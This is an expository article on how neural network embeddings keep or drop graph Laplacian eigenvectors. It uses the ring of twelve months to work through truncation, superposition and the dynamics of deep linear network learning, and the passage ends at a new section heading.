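# Which graph eigenvectors a neural network keeps when dimensions are limited

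## Graph eigenvectors and what it means for a network to keep one

A neural network that processes words represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. Related words usually get related embeddings, and for some families of words the relation has a definite shape. The months, the standard example, form a ring because December leads back to January. In ordinary text, two months tend to appear together more often the closer they are in the calendar. From this pattern, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived that if a model learns its embeddings from word co-occurrence alone, the months should lie on a circle, with weaker waves on top that rise and fall twice a year, three times a year, and so on.

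Twelve points can span up to eleven dimensions once their average position is subtracted. A network must fit many other words into a fixed number of dimensions, so it may not have room for every wave. Some networks keep the slow waves and drop the fast ones, as is usually expected. Others drop a slow wave and keep a fast one, or keep the right waves at the wrong strengths. Telling these cases apart requires a list of the possible waves, ordered from slow to fast, and a way to measure how much of each wave an embedding contains.

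### Energy on a graph

A *concept graph* has one node for each concept and an edge between related concepts, weighted by how similar the two concepts are or how often they occur together. The matrix $A$ holds the edge weights, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's degree, which is the sum of the node's edge weights. The *graph Laplacian* is $L = D - A$.

The Laplacian is useful because it measures how much a pattern changes along the edges. Suppose each node $i$ carries a number $x_i$, for instance one coordinate of its embedding. Multiplying out gives

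$$x^\top L x = \sum_i D_{ii}x_i^2 - 2\sum_{\text{edges}} A_{ij}x_ix_j = \sum_{\text{edges}} A_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2 .$$

This sum of squared differences across edges is the *Dirichlet energy* of the pattern. It is small when neighbours carry similar numbers and large when they carry different ones. For an embedding with several coordinates, one adds up the energies of the coordinates, which gives the weighted sum of squared distances between neighbouring concepts. (Some authors count each edge once in each direction. That doubles the energy and changes nothing else.)

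A *mode* is an eigenvector $u_k$ of the graph's matrix $L$, with $Lu_k = \lambda_k u_k$. If $u_k$ has length one, its energy is $u_k^\top L u_k = \lambda_k$. The eigenvalue therefore measures the mode's *frequency*, which is how fast it varies from node to node. On a ring, it is more natural to give the frequency as the number $k$ of full waves around the ring, which orders the modes the same way.

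The smoothest modes minimise the energy. The modes are orthogonal and span all patterns, so any pattern $x$ of length one is a mixture $\sum_k c_k u_k$ whose squared coefficients add up to one. Its energy is $\sum_k c_k^2\lambda_k$, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, which is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one. On a connected graph the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its mode is the constant pattern, the same number at every node. If $x$ must be orthogonal to that pattern, the next mode has the lowest energy, and if $x$ must be orthogonal to both, the mode after that does. *A Spectral Decomposition Framework for Multiscale Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Huang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2026) describes the eigendecomposition as a repeated choice of the smoothest pattern that the earlier modes do not cover.

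Using the lowest non-constant modes as coordinates gives the *spectral embedding* of the graph. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, proved that if a set of representations minimises the Dirichlet energy without being degenerate, its first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant modes. These components are the directions along which the representations vary most, and researchers use them to plot network representations. The paper also measured the energy inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it read pairs of neighbouring words from a ring of otherwise unrelated words. The energy fell as the text grew longer, and the ring appeared in the representations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) applies the same measure to other models and graphs. Longer contexts generally brought adjacent words closer together, though a few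 combinations of model and graph improved early and then got worse.

The theorem needs the condition about degeneracy because placing every concept at the same point gives zero energy. Low energy therefore cannot by itself explain why a network places the months in a circle instead of at a single point. Something else has to keep them apart, and in a trained network the loss does this.

### The ring of twelve months

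Take twelve nodes in a ring and give each edge between neighbours the weight 1. Every node has degree 2, so $L$ has 2 on its diagonal, $-1$ for neighbouring months and 0 elsewhere. Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. As Karkada and colleagues note, sine and cosine waves diagonalise any matrix of this kind. One can check it for a cosine with phase step $\theta = 2\pi k/12$ per month. At month $j$ the Laplacian gives

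$$2\cos(\theta j) - \cos(\theta(j-1)) - \cos(\theta(j+1)) = (2 - 2\cos\theta)\cos(\theta j),$$

which is the same wave times a constant. The eigenvalues are therefore $2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/12)$ for $k = 0$ to 6. For $k = 1$ to 5 there are two modes with the same eigenvalue, a cosine and a sine. The constant ($k=0$) and the wave that alternates between plus and minus every month ($k=6$) each occur once, which makes twelve modes in all.

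| Waves around the ring, $k$ | Number of modes | Eigenvalue of $L$ | Eigenvalue of $S = 4I - L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Two of these values are easy to confirm by hand. The cosine with $k=3$ repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0. Its squares add up to 6, and each of the twelve edges contributes a squared difference of 1, so the value is 12/6 = 2. The cosine with $k=6$ alternates between 1 and −1. Its squares add up to 12, and each edge contributes 4, so the value is 48/12 = 4.

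The two modes with $k=1$ produce the circle. They give month $j$ the coordinates $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$, up to a common scale, which places the twelve months at evenly spaced points in calendar order. The $k=2$ pair also produces a circle, but the year goes around it twice, so months six apart, such as January and July, share a point and can't be distinguished by this pair alone. Adding the $k=2$ pair to the $k=1$ pair bends the flat ring into the extra dimensions.

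### What a limited number of dimensions keeps

Networks usually minimise a loss other than Dirichlet energy. A word-embedding model, for example, adjusts its embeddings until their inner products match a table of similarities between words. For the ring, a simple table of this kind is $S = 4I - L$, which has the entry 2 for a month with itself, 1 for neighbouring months and 0 for all other pairs. Since $Su_k = (4-\lambda_k)u_k$, $S$ has the same modes as $L$ but its eigenvalues run in the opposite order, so the smoothest mode has the largest eigenvalue.

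If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix $E$ with $d$ columns, the matrix of their inner products, called the *Gram matrix* $G = EE^\top$, has rank at most $d$. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best rank-$d$ approximation to $S$ in total squared error keeps the $d$ eigenvalues of largest size with their eigenvectors and sets the rest to zero. The error is the sum of the squares of the discarded eigenvalues. Principal component analysis rests on the same fact. Among all linear maps to a given number of dimensions, it has the smallest reconstruction error, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

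The squared entries of $S$ add up to 72. With three dimensions, the best choice is the constant and the circle, which leaves an error of 28.1. Adding one of the $k=2$ modes as a fourth dimension reduces the error to 19.1. Adding one of the $k=5$ modes instead would reduce it from 28.1 by only 0.07, so the fast wave would barely improve a model's fit to this table.

Under the theorem, the embedding keeps the modes with the largest eigenvalues, regardless of frequency. These are the slow waves only if the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. Suppose months five steps apart were similar, instead of adjacent months. The new table would have the same modes and the same eigenvalues, but with those of $k=1$ and $k=5$ swapped. A three-dimensional embedding would now keep the constant and the $k=5$ pair, and drop the calendar circle.

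Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) give a real example from music in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They counted how often the 24 major and minor triads occur close together in 371 Bach chorales, listing the chords in chromatic order (C, C sharp, D and so on), which also forms a ring of twelve for each type of chord. The strongest pair of dimensions was the wave with $k=5$. Its cosine similarity to the positions they had derived from symmetry was 0.98 per chord. Musicians call this arrangement the circle of fifths. Roots a fifth apart are seven semitones apart. Over seven semitones, the $k=5$ wave completes three full turns less one twelfth of a turn, so it places those roots side by side.

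Whether the chords are a counterexample to "low frequency first" depends on the graph. On the chromatic ring, the leading mode is nearly the most jagged one. On a ring whose edges join chords a fifth apart, the same pattern is the smoothest after the constant. A claim that a network favors low frequencies must therefore name the graph. If the edge weights come from the same counts that the network fits, some agreement is almost automatic, so it is weaker evidence than agreement with a graph fixed in advance, such as the calendar. On the ring, the smoothest modes are exactly the strongest ones because all nodes have the same degree. Where degrees differ, $L$ and $A$ no longer share their eigenvectors, and the smoothest modes need not be the strongest.

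### Retained strength

To find out what a trained network kept, one can compare its Gram matrix with each mode in turn. The *retained strength* of mode $u_k$ is

$$r_k = u_k^\top G u_k = \lVert E^\top u_k\rVert^2 .$$

The strength $r_k$ is the sum of the squared amounts of the mode $u_k$ in each coordinate of the embedding. If $r_k$ is zero, no coordinate contains any of the mode, and the network has dropped it. Rotating the embedding leaves $G$ unchanged, so $r_k$ does not depend on whether a mode lines up with single neurons or spreads across many. Huang and colleagues call this quantity the "response magnitude" and use it to analyse two-dimensional maps of large data sets. Because the modes are orthonormal, the strengths add up to the total squared length of the embeddings. Dividing by that total makes it possible to compare networks whose embeddings differ in scale.

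The Dirichlet energy of an embedding, $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$, can mislead because it combines all the strengths into one number, so embeddings with different strengths can have the same energy. For example, the best four-dimensional embedding for the ring has an energy of 5, and so does an embedding that contains only the jagged $k=5$ pair, with a strength of 0.67 for each of its two modes.

The best rank-4 factorisation of $S$ uses the coordinates $\sqrt{4-\lambda_k}\,u_k$ for the modes it keeps, so the retained strength of a kept mode equals its eigenvalue in $S$. The constant has strength 4, and the two circle modes have 3.73 each. This leaves one dimension for the $k=2$ pair, which would need two. That dimension can hold the cosine, the sine or any blend of them without changing the error, and the strengths of the two modes always add up to 3 out of a possible 6, so it is safer on a ring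 to report the total for each pair. All modes with $k=3$ or more have strength zero.

Subtracting the average of the embeddings first, as studies of month embeddings usually do, removes the constant mode. Four dimensions then hold both complete pairs, with totals of 7.46 for $k=1$ and 6 for $k=2$. In the Wikipedia text that Storan and colleagues analysed, the four leading eigenvalues for the months fall into these two pairs. In real data, the eigenvalues within a pair are only approximately equal, because co-occurrence counts are not perfectly symmetric around the year.

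These strengths are an example of *truncation*, in which the leading modes are present at the strengths that the spectral account predicts and the rest are absent. Storan and colleagues conclude from their theory that too small an embedding dimension cuts off the components with the smallest eigenvalues. *Distortion* is any other departure from the full set of modes, either an unexpected selection or unexpected relative strengths. For example, a network would show distortion if it kept the $k=5$ pair but not the $k=2$ pair, or if its $k=2$ circle were larger than its $k=1$ circle.

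The prediction depends on the training objective. A linear autoencoder uses only linear maps to compress its input through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. If the same weights encode and decode, the optimal solution projects the data onto its leading principal components (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*). This projection gives each kept mode a strength of exactly 1, so equal strengths are pure truncation in this autoencoder, although they would count as distortion in a factorisation of $S$.

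An embedding can also contain more modes than it has dimensions, because one coordinate can blend several waves. The two-dimensional maps of Huang and colleagues blend many. For an artificial data set shaped like a loop with fine oscillations, two modes captured the overall circle, but reproducing the oscillations took modes from near the high-frequency end of the spectrum. Such an embedding has small non-zero strengths at many frequencies, whereas the Eckart–Young solution for the ring blends modes only within a tied pair.

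### Overlapping features and missing modes

The smallest example of truncation has two nodes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small autoencoder with two correlated features, $a$ and $b$, and capacity for only one. The autoencoder represents $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and ignores $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. On a graph with a single edge between $a$ and $b$, the sum is the smooth mode, with eigenvalue 0, and the difference is the jagged mode, with eigenvalue 2.

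If both features are rarely active and independent, a network can represent both in its one dimension through *superposition*, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because reading out one feature also picks up part of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of two features that are each either 0 or 1 and point in opposite directions along a line. A decoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, reads both correctly unless they are active at the same time, so its accuracy approaches perfection as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either feature. The Gram matrix of this arrangement has a retained strength of 0 for the smooth mode and 2 for the jagged one, the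 reverse of what happened with correlated features. When correlations make each feature informative about the others, a linear decoder can recover overlapping features without a ReLU, which Prieto and colleagues call *linear superposition*. Twelve correlated features in a few dimensions can be in linear superposition, with the overlap between neighbours helping the reconstruction.

The same reversal can happen on the ring. Suppose each month is placed exactly opposite the month six steps away and at right angles to all the others, which takes six dimensions. Mode $k$ then has strength $1-(-1)^k$, which is 2 for odd $k$ and 0 for even $k$. The slow wave with $k=2$ is gone, and the fast wave with $k=5$ is as strong as the circle. A rank limit of six cannot explain this, since the best rank-6 approximation of $S$ would include both $k=2$ modes and leave out $k=5$.

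A mode can be missing because the embedding has too few dimensions. The rank-4 factorisation lacks the $k=3$ modes only because stronger modes fill the available dimensions, and adding dimensions for them would lower the error. A mode can also be missing because training was too short. Networks that start from small weights can learn strong modes long before weak ones, so a wide network might lack a mode with eigenvalue 0.27 only because training stopped early.

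The remaining possibility is that keeping the mode does not reduce the loss. The alternating wave $k=6$ has eigenvalue 0 in $S$, so an exact fit leaves it out even with twelve dimensions and unlimited training. A penalty on large weights can eliminate other modes too. Minimising half the squared error plus $\mu$ times the total squared length of the embeddings reduces each mode's strength from its eigenvalue to that eigenvalue minus $\mu$, or to zero if the eigenvalue is smaller than $\mu$. At $\mu = 1.5$, the modes with $k=4$ and $k=5$ vanish even though there are enough dimensions for them, and the $k=3$ modes shrink from 2 to 0.5.

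Widening the layer and training for longer can test whether a mode is missing because the layer is too narrow or because training was too short. The width test needs care, because a wider layer can change which arrangement has the lowest loss. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on twelve features with ring-shaped correlations. The features formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, but opposed pairs with six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, orthogonal to the others. No circle is visible there either, but no mode is missing, because the Gram matrix is the identity and every mode has a retained strength of 1.

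## A deep linear network that learns one eigenvector at a time

For a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, we can calculate exactly how short training and a narrow hidden layer affect each mode. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations for these *deep linear networks*. A deep linear network can compute only the linear maps that a single weight matrix could compute. But its output depends on the product of two matrices, so the size of each matrix affects how fast the other changes. As a result, gradient descent from small weights learns strong modes before weak ones, which is called *sequential mode learning*.

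### The equation for a single mode

The ring of twelve months can be the training data. The input for a month is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that month's position and 0 elsewhere. A matrix $W_1$ maps the input to the hidden layer, and a matrix $W_2$ maps the hidden layer to twelve outputs. The target output for a month is its row in the similarity table $S = 4I - L$. Multiplying $W_1$ by the one-hot vector for month $i$ gives column $i$ of $W_1$, so that column is the month's embedding. The Gram matrix of the embeddings is $G = W_1^\top W_1$.

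Half the squared error over all twelve months is $\tfrac12\lVert S - W_2W_1\rVert^2$. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent follows

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(S - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (S - W_2W_1)W_1^\top .$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the data, and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The equations couple every weight to every other, but they separate if each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of the other modes. Let $W_1$ pass a mode into its hidden direction with weight $c$, and let $W_2$ pass it on to the output with weight $d$. If $s$ is the mode's eigenvalue in $S$, then

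$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

The product $a = cd$ is the amount of the mode in the network's output. By the product rule, $\tau\,da/dt = (c^2 + d^2)(s - a)$. The difference $c^2 - d^2$ stays constant during training, because its two contributions to the derivative cancel. If both weights start out small, they therefore remain almost equal, and setting $c = d$ gives

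$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the solution is the S-shaped curve

$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}} .$$

Setting $a = s/2$ gives the half-learning time, $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$, which is close to $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{a_0}$ when $a_0$ is small. Apart from the change in the logarithm, a mode with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long to reach the halfway point.

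With $c = d$, the mode's retained strength is $r = c^2 = a$, so the curve describes both the embedding and the output. After complete training, each mode's retained strength equals its eigenvalue in $S$, as in the best factorisation of $S$.

With random initial weights, modes can share a hidden direction. These modes push each other apart as they grow, which changes the learning times somewhat. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units on 32 orthogonal inputs, whose 1,000 features they generated from a five-level tree. When the random weights started small, the formula approximated the learning curves well. A network with tanh units behaved similarly, though they cautioned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

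### Learning times on the ring

This example uses $\tau = 1$ and an initial strength of $a_0 = 0.001$ for every mode. For $k=5$, the eigenvalue is 0.268, so $\ln(0.268/0.001) = 5.59$, and dividing by $2 \times 0.268$ gives a half-learning time of 10.4. The table lists each mode's half-learning time and its retained strength at three moments of training. Strengths are per mode, so a pair has twice the strength shown.

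| Waves $k$ | Eigenvalue $s$ | Half-learning time | Strength at $t=2$ | Strength at $t=5$ | Strength at $t=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 1.1 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 10.4 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0 | never | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

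For $k=6$ the equation becomes $da/dt = -2a^2$, so the alternating wave slowly fades from its initial strength. All the other modes eventually reach their eigenvalues.

The network learns the eigenvectors one at a time because it has two layers. With a single weight matrix, each mode follows $\tau\,db/dt = s - b$ and covers half the distance to its eigenvalue by $t = 0.69$, whatever the eigenvalue's size. The slow and fast waves therefore grow together in fixed proportion.

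Even a two-layer network doesn't learn strictly one eigenvector at a time. The two modes of a pair have the same eigenvalue, so the network learns them together. Neighbouring pairs also overlap in time. A mode takes $\ln(81)/2s$, or about $2.2/s$, to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. The rise takes 0.59 for $k=1$ and 0.73 for $k=2$, but their half-learning times are only 0.23 apart. Smaller initial weights separate the rises, because they lengthen the wait before each rise without changing its duration. The steps become perfectly sharp only in the limit as the initial weights go to zero.

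For the same reason, the order depends on the random initialisation. If a $k=2$ mode started four times stronger than the circle, at 0.004 instead of 0.001, both would reach half strength at the same time. With a typical initial strength of one millionth, the $k=2$ mode would need to start about sixteen times stronger to catch up by then. In a single training run from moderately small weights, the network can therefore learn two nearby modes in the wrong order without contradicting the theory.

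While some modes are missing, the network's output contains similarities that the training data do not. When the network has learned only the constant and the circle, the predicted similarity between months two steps apart is $(4 + 3.73)/12 = 0.64$, although the correct entry in $S$ is 0. Adding the $k=2$ pair lowers it to 0.39, and adding the $k=3$ pair lowers it to 0.06. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes the same effect in a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The predicted probability that a salmon can fly rises while the network learns to distinguish animals from plants, and falls once the network learns to distinguish birds from fish.

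### Stopping early and narrowing the hidden layer

If training stops at $t=2$, the network has learned the five strongest modes almost fully and the four weakest non-zero modes only slightly. The result resembles a rank-5 approximation of $S$, except that the two $k=3$ modes are at 60% of their final strength. Early stopping gives a clean truncation only if the modes rise at times far enough apart for training to end between two rises.

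A hidden layer with five units truncates cleanly without early stopping, because the product $W_2W_1$ then has rank at most five. Baldi and Hornik worked out in 1989 where gradient descent can come to rest in a linear network. Saxe and colleagues explain in terms of modes that a hidden layer of width $m$ can hold any $m$ of the non-zero modes at a resting point, but that point is stable only if it holds the $m$ strongest. For the ring and a width of three, there are 165 ways to choose three of the eleven non-zero modes, and the only stable choice is the constant with the $k=1$ pair.

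The other selections are unstable because a stronger mode can displace a weaker one. Suppose a hidden unit carries a mode with eigenvalue $s_w$, while a mode with a larger eigenvalue $s_v$ is missing. Give the missing mode small weights of size $\varepsilon$ into and out of the same unit. Inserting these into the training equations gives, to first order,

$$\tau\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (s_v - s_w)\,\varepsilon .$$

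The missing mode grows exponentially and eventually displaces the other mode in the unit. If it were the weaker of the two, it would shrink away under the same equation. If the eigenvalues were equal, neither mode would displace the other.

A network with five hidden units therefore ends with the constant, the $k=1$ pair and the $k=2$ pair at full strength, and its squared error stays at 10.1. Its $k=3$ modes end at zero, whereas in a network with twelve hidden units the strength of each $k=3$ mode continues to rise from 1.20 at $t=2$ to its final value of 2.

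With enough width and time, a balanced linear network learns every non-zero mode, so the order of learning alone can explain only temporary truncation. This truncation can last a long time, because the delay before the network learns a mode grows roughly as $1/s$. Comparing the retained strengths at two late checkpoints helps somewhat to detect a mode the network has not yet learned, but such a mode grows very little between checkpoints. Between $t=2$ and $t=5$, for example, the strength of each $k=5$ mode rises only from 0.003 to 0.014.

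### Features that vary smoothly over a graph

The learning times above are for the table $S$, which is only one way to turn a ring into training data. Saxe and colleagues, in their work on semantic development, instead generated a long list of features for each concept. They drew each feature's values over the graph from a Gaussian with inverse covariance $L + I/\sigma^2$. This distribution makes patterns with low Dirichlet energy more likely, so neighbouring concepts tend to share features. The term $I/\sigma^2$ adds variation that does not depend on the graph and keeps the variance of the constant pattern finite.

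With many features, the covariance between concepts approaches $(L + I/\sigma^2)^{-1}$. It has the same eigenvectors as $L$, and the singular values that determine the speed of learning are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_k + 1/\sigma^2}} .$$

The smoothest mode always has the largest singular value. On periodic lattices such as the ring, the network therefore learns sine and cosine waves from the lowest frequency to the highest, as Saxe and colleagues report. The formula also covers graphs whose nodes have different degrees, provided that every node is a concept. However, the features were constructed to be smooth on the graph, and whether real features of months vary in this way is an empirical question.

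The spacing of the learning times changes too. Take $\sigma = 4$, edges of weight 1 and enough features to give the constant mode a singular value of 4. With $a_0 = 0.001$ again, the half-learning times are 2.1 for $k=1$, 3.5 for $k=2$, 6.1 for $k=5$ and 6.3 for $k=6$. The network now learns the alternating wave soon after the $k=5$ pair, although it never learned that wave from $S$. The ring is the same in both cases, so predicting when the network will learn a fast wave requires the singular values of the training data as well as the graph.

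Trees and clusters produce larger groups of equal singular values than rings do. In a regularly branching tree, all distinctions at one level have the same singular value, so the network learns the whole level at once. In a cluster, the network learns the shared pattern first, then all the differences between individual members together. If a narrow layer has room for only part of such a group, the singular values do not determine which part it keeps.

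### Other strengths after complete training

Small, balanced initial weights put the modes in order and also ensure that the embedding ends with the strengths in the table. Many pairs of matrices have the product $S$, because multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and $W_2$ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. It does change the Gram matrix, unless $Q$ is a rotation. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and compared the similarities among each network's hidden representations. These similarities were nearly identical when the two networks started from small weights, but differed when they started from large weights, even though both networks had learned the same map from inputs to outputs.

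Researchers call training *lazy* if the hidden representations barely change and *rich* if they adapt to the task. Large initial weights tend to produce lazy training, but the relative size of the two layers matters as well. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for initial weights that satisfy

$$W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \delta I .$$

Gradient descent preserves this relation throughout training. The layers are balanced when $\delta = 0$. A large positive $\delta$ makes the second layer larger, and a large negative $\delta$ makes the first layer larger. In wide networks, LeCun initialisation, a common random initialisation, comes close to satisfying the relation, so the solutions are also relevant to networks whose weights were not specially prepared.

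On the ring with twelve hidden units, the preserved relation fixes the final embedding. Multiplying it by $W_1^\top$ on the left and $W_1$ on the right, and inserting $W_2W_1 = S$, gives $S^2 - G^2 = \delta G$. The retained strength of a mode with eigenvalue $s$ is therefore

$$r = -\frac{\delta}{2} + \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}} .$$

| Waves $k$ | First layer larger, $\delta=-10$ | Balanced, $\delta=0$ | Second layer larger, $\delta=10$ |
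|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 4 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 3.73 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three networks compute exactly the same outputs. If the first layer is larger, the embedding contains every wave at nearly the same strength, so the months are almost orthogonal and the ring is hard to see. The embedding also contains the alternating wave, which the output does not use. This wave is left over from the initial weights, and the loss does not remove it. If the second layer is larger, the embedding is more concentrated on the slow waves than $S$ is. The $k=5$ waves then have a strength of only 0.007 and look truncated, although the network has finished learning them. Comparing the embedding before and after training can reveal waves that come from initialisation, and checking the network's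 outputs can show whether it has learned a wave that is faint in the embedding.

The imbalance also makes the network learn the modes at nearly the same time. For a single mode, the training equation becomes $\tau\,da/dt = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4a^2}\,(s - a)$. With $\delta = 10$ or $-10$, the square root stays between 10 and 13 for every mode of the ring. All the modes then reach half strength after about 0.07 units of time, much as they would in a network with one weight matrix. The solutions of Dominé and colleagues assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, so they do not describe a bottleneck.

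Adding layers also changes the strengths. In the deeper networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, each of $n$ balanced weight matrices contributes an equal factor to a mode, which is $s^{1/n}$ at the end of training. The retained strength is therefore $s^{2/n}$ after the first matrix and $s^{4/n}$ after the second. With three matrices, a $k=1$ mode ends up 2.4 times as strong as a $k=4$ mode in the first hidden layer and 5.8 times as strong in the second, compared with 3.73 times in the network with two matrices. Whether an embedding appears to exaggerate slow waves can thus depend on which layer one measures.

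The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, which one-hot vectors provide. If the network is instead an autoencoder that reconstructs twelve correlated numbers with covariance matrix $S$, the equation becomes $\tau\,da/dt = 2sa(1-a)$. The network still learns the modes in the same order, with half-learning times of 0.9 for $k=1$ and 12.9 for $k=5$. But every non-zero mode ends with a strength of 1, so slow and fast waves differ in strength only during training.

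A more recent solution follows the hidden representation directly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, assume that the second layer learns so quickly that it is always optimal for the current hidden layer. They also put a penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ on the weights of the second layer. With one-hot inputs and the targets in $S$, their equation for the retained strength of a mode becomes

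$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma s^2 r}{(1 + \gamma r)^2} .$$

The initial growth rate depends on $s^2$ instead of $s$, so strong modes have a larger head start. The rate for $k=1$ is 194 times the rate for $k=5$. Nothing penalises the first layer, so the strengths never stop growing. In the long run they grow in proportion to $s$, so their relative sizes approach those in the balanced network. Yang and colleagues study this process for two concepts, shape and colour, and measure whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red and blue objects. The two directions can align well during training and less well later, as a weaker mode that combines shape and colour catches up. They found that the initial scale controls the best alignment the network reaches during training.

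### Weighting the errors

A loss that counts some errors more than others can change the order without any change in the concepts' similarities. Suppose the loss multiplies the squared error in each mode by a weight $w$. The balanced equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2wa(s - a),$$

and the half-learning time is now about $\frac{\tau}{2ws}\ln\frac{s}{a_0}$. With $w = 1/s$, the eigenvalue remains only inside the logarithm. On the ring, all the non-zero modes reach half strength between $t = 2.8$ and $t = 4.1$, the $k=5$ pair slightly before the others. With $w = 1/s^2$, the order reverses. The $k=5$ pair reaches half strength at 0.7, while the circle needs until 15.3.

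In all these cases, a network with enough hidden units ends with the same strengths, because the weighted loss is still lowest when the output equals $S$. In a narrow layer, leaving out a mode adds $ws^2$ to the loss, so the layer keeps the modes with the largest $ws^2$. With $w = 1/s$ these are still the slow waves, even though the network learns all the waves at nearly the same time. With $w = 1/s^2$ every non-zero mode adds the same amount, so the lowest loss can be reached with any of them. For weights in between, such as $w = s^{-3/2}$, a wide network learns fast waves first, while the best solution for a narrow layer still consists of slow waves. We therefore cannot predict what a narrow layer will keep from the learning order unless we also know how the loss weights the errors.

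Weighting by mode simplifies the calculation but is unusual in practice. A training set more often weights concepts, for instance because May occurs in more sentences than February. Such weights break the symmetry of the ring, and the modes no longer evolve independently. A wide enough network can still fit $S$ exactly, but a narrow one approximates a version of $S$ in which frequent months count more, and the patterns it keeps may not be pure sine and cosine waves.

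### From linear networks to language models and ReLU networks

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, apply the linear theory to a simplified language model. They treat each context's embedding as free parameters instead of the output of a transformer. They summarize the training data in a table that records which words ever follow each context, regardless of how often, with each context's average over all words subtracted. When there are at least as many dimensions as words and the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the embeddings approximately factor this table. Each mode is then retained with a strength proportional to its singular value, as in the balanced linear network.

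Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with sentences about the attributes of plants and animals. The strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals. To show that stronger modes are learned first, they replace the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error, which turns the model into the two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues had solved. This supports the order of learning but not the learning times. Under cross-entropy without a weight penalty, the embeddings keep growing, so a mode has no final strength and the time it takes to reach half of it is undefined. They also assume enough dimensions to avoid a bottleneck, so the result does not predict which modes a smaller model would drop.

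Nonlinear hidden units raise a more basic difficulty, because a ReLU unit passes on information only about the inputs that activate it. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a ReLU network as a collection of linear pathways that switch on and off depending on the input. Each pathway learns from the correlations among the examples for which it is active. If the pathways' correlation matrices share their singular vectors and the weights align with them, the training equations again separate into modes.

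They tested this description on a classification problem with four points. Two coordinates form an exclusive-or pattern, which no linear boundary can separate, and a third coordinate separates the classes by a margin of $2\Delta$. One set of pathways uses the third coordinate, and another treats each point separately. In simulations with 128 hidden units, the ReLU network followed whichever set learned faster. The two sets learn equally fast at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Below that value, the network learned a nonlinear boundary, although a linear one would also have worked.

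The months would pose a similar problem, because a pathway that is active only from January to June receives data from a six-month arc, and the modes of an arc are not the waves of the full ring. A ReLU network could then learn strong modes first in every pathway without learning the waves of the whole year in order of frequency. Yang and colleagues also found that in very wide ReLU networks, the hidden representation depended more on the inputs and less on the targets than the linear theory predicts. In the twelve-month example, only the targets contain the ring, since all one-hot inputs are equally far apart.

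## Curve fitting and modular addition: when low frequencies are favoured

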